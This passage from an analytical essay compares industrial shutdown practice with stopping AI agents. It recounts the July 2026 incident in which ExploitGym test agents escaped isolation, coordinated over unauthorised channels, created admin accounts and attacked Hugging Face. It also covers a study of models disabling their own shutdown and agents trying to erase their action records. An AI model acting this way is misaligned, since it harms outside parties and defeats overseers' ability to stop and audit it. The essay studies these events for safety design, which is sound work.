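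But the article does not define a safe state, and it qualifies the whole list of powers with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider must work out what a safe state means for each system. This clause also relies on a person to decide and act, whereas a trip acts automatically. HSE's caution about relying on operators is a reason not to treat a stop button as a complete protection system.

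No provider has to comply with the article yet. It applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because their use is listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the Union's existing product legislation. These dates are set by the amended *Article 113*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the first date was previously 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Under the regulation, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

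The article concerns systems that a provider supplies to someone else, so it is a poor fit for the agents that caused the July incident, which OpenAI was running in its own tests.

### How long it took to stop the July agents

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The times below are in UTC.

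| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an overloaded software store, find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
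| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new runs and connects its agents with the attack |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
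| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more saved version from the same family |

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyse it. The disclosure did not yet name OpenAI. OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack had ended and concerned a different target, OpenAI's own infrastructure. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

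OpenAI's staff began to stop the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account, which staff deleted about eight hours later. Shutting down the last known version of the research model took ten days from the alert. The delay shows that stopping every copy of a model is much harder than stopping one test.

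Besides stopping the agents, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Agents had also changed OpenAI's network in a way that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet, and this hazard would have remained even with no agent running. In another case, agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in a shared store, and a later test could have loaded the replacement automatically when it started. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened, but the case shows that restarting a system can be more dangerous than leaving it stopped.

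OpenAI did not deliberately stop the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of their runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face fell. Hugging Face's decision to cut off access then kept the remaining agents out. METR did not examine how OpenAI responded to the incident, so the times given for OpenAI's actions come from the company.

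An earlier stop would probably have prevented more harm than a faster one on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The advice of 27 June is easier to understand given that a test of hacking produces activity that looks like hacking. For the same reason, staff need a rule, written before the test begins, for what counts as leaving the test.

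Since the incident, OpenAI has been developing tools that can stop every test of a given type, or every run by a given kind of agent, with one action. It is also working on a system that ends a test automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alarm, which would make the arrangement closer to fail-safe.

### Restarting after a pause

A stopped agent also needs the equivalent of a plant's latch. In July, OpenAI carried out one restart with a weak latch and one stop with a stronger one.

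Before the tests resumed on 7 July, staff had rebuilt the software store, removed a password that many agents shared, and blocked the flaw that had given agents control. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. Repairing one fault gives little information about how many others remain, as the NRC's staff had argued about the relay failure at Kahl.

The rebuild had also erased the agents' old messages, but agents running on the research model soon found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI had trained that model while an earlier message board was in use, and its later review found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Cleaning the shared store therefore probably left that tendency in place.

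The halt of 25 July went further, because it covered the model as well as the test. The incident itself triggered the halt, five days after OpenAI had found evidence that its agents were involved. OpenAI moved the model's saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations, so that nobody could restart the model with an ordinary command. OpenAI decided on each restart separately, subject to network and environment limits, monitoring and review. Even the less risky cyber tests did not restart automatically.

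OpenAI made these decisions itself. An internal group of safety leaders advises its management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety practices. At Darlington, by contrast, Ontario Hydro could not raise the reactor to full power until the Canadian regulator was satisfied. An internal decision can be quicker, which is useful when something has to be stopped. It is less reassuring for a restart, because the people who judge the repairs work for the company that is losing time. OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

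OpenAI also suspended its model for long tasks until it had added monitoring. In August, Help Net Security reported, the company paused a major training run because of cyber risks. Such a pause is useful mainly for the work done during it, because the hazard will remain if the safeguards haven't changed by the restart.

### Do models interfere with their own shutdown?

A stop command is unreliable if the agent can disable it. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would disable one in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave each model a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down before it could finish. The model could change the program that would carry out the shutdown.

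The researchers ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown and kept working on the problems. In the most extreme case, a model did so in 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Behaviour varied greatly between models and depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to solve all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would keep them from finishing, so they had to choose between the two instructions. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

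Conflicting instructions plausibly caused much of the interference, since the wording of the instructions had such a large effect in Palisade's own trials. METR's findings are also evidence against a general drive for self-preservation. Some of the July agents volunteered for experiments that risked their own tasks to gain information for the others, and several crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Those agents seem to have been pursuing a shared way to pass the test, even when this meant losing their own runs.

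Someone designing a shutdown, though, cares less about the motive than the result. Instructions often conflict in real work. The company with the two databases might tell its agent to finish by midnight and also to stop whenever an operator asks. If the agent stops only when the operator has worded the request well, the company cannot rely on it to stop.

The remedy is to put the stop out of the agent's reach. Palisade deliberately left the shutdown program where the model could change it, to test what models would do with that access. The result does not show that a model could defeat a stop run by a separate computer that it has no permission to use.

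An agent may also find an interruption useful. Some of the July agents tried to trigger a reset of their own working environment, which would have erased part of the record of their recent actions. METR found no evidence that they succeeded. A developer should still store the record where a reset can't erase it, or a stop may destroy the evidence needed to decide whether to restart.

### What an unnecessary stop costs

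For many AI agents, a false stop does far less harm than a spurious trip does to a plant. An agent searching documents can usually resume after a few minutes with nothing lost. The migrating agent is more like a chemical plant, because stopping it can make things worse.

False stops are also likely to be far more frequent for AI agents. In the earlier calculation, each trip channel gave one false signal every ten years. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 1,000, or ten a day. If each false stop takes half an hour to review, the staff spend five hours a day on reviews. If one of the ten leaves a job half done that takes two days to repair, that repair takes more time than all ten reviews. The developer can save more time by making jobs safe to interrupt than by speeding up the reviews.

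How much work a false stop wastes also determines how sure staff should be before they act. Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes one day's work and a real incident wastes 99 days' work. Stopping then wastes less work on average whenever the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real. This supports OpenAI's newer rule of pausing when in doubt.

The same calculation gives a different result for stopping every copy of a widely used model. One false alarm would interrupt all its customers at once, including some in the middle of their own migrations. Spurious trips cause a similar problem in linked plants. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence to stop all copies than to pause one agent, unless the possible harm is correspondingly greater.

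There is little evidence from AI systems for such calculations. OpenAI's technical report gives detailed times for the stops in July, but no estimate of the losses from interrupted work and no count of false alarms. Help Net Security's figure for computing power covers monitoring agents, not stopping them. The oil and gas industry records spurious trips in the OREDA database. AI developers could begin a similar record, noting for each stop what the agent was doing, whether the alarm was real, and how long the work took to recover.
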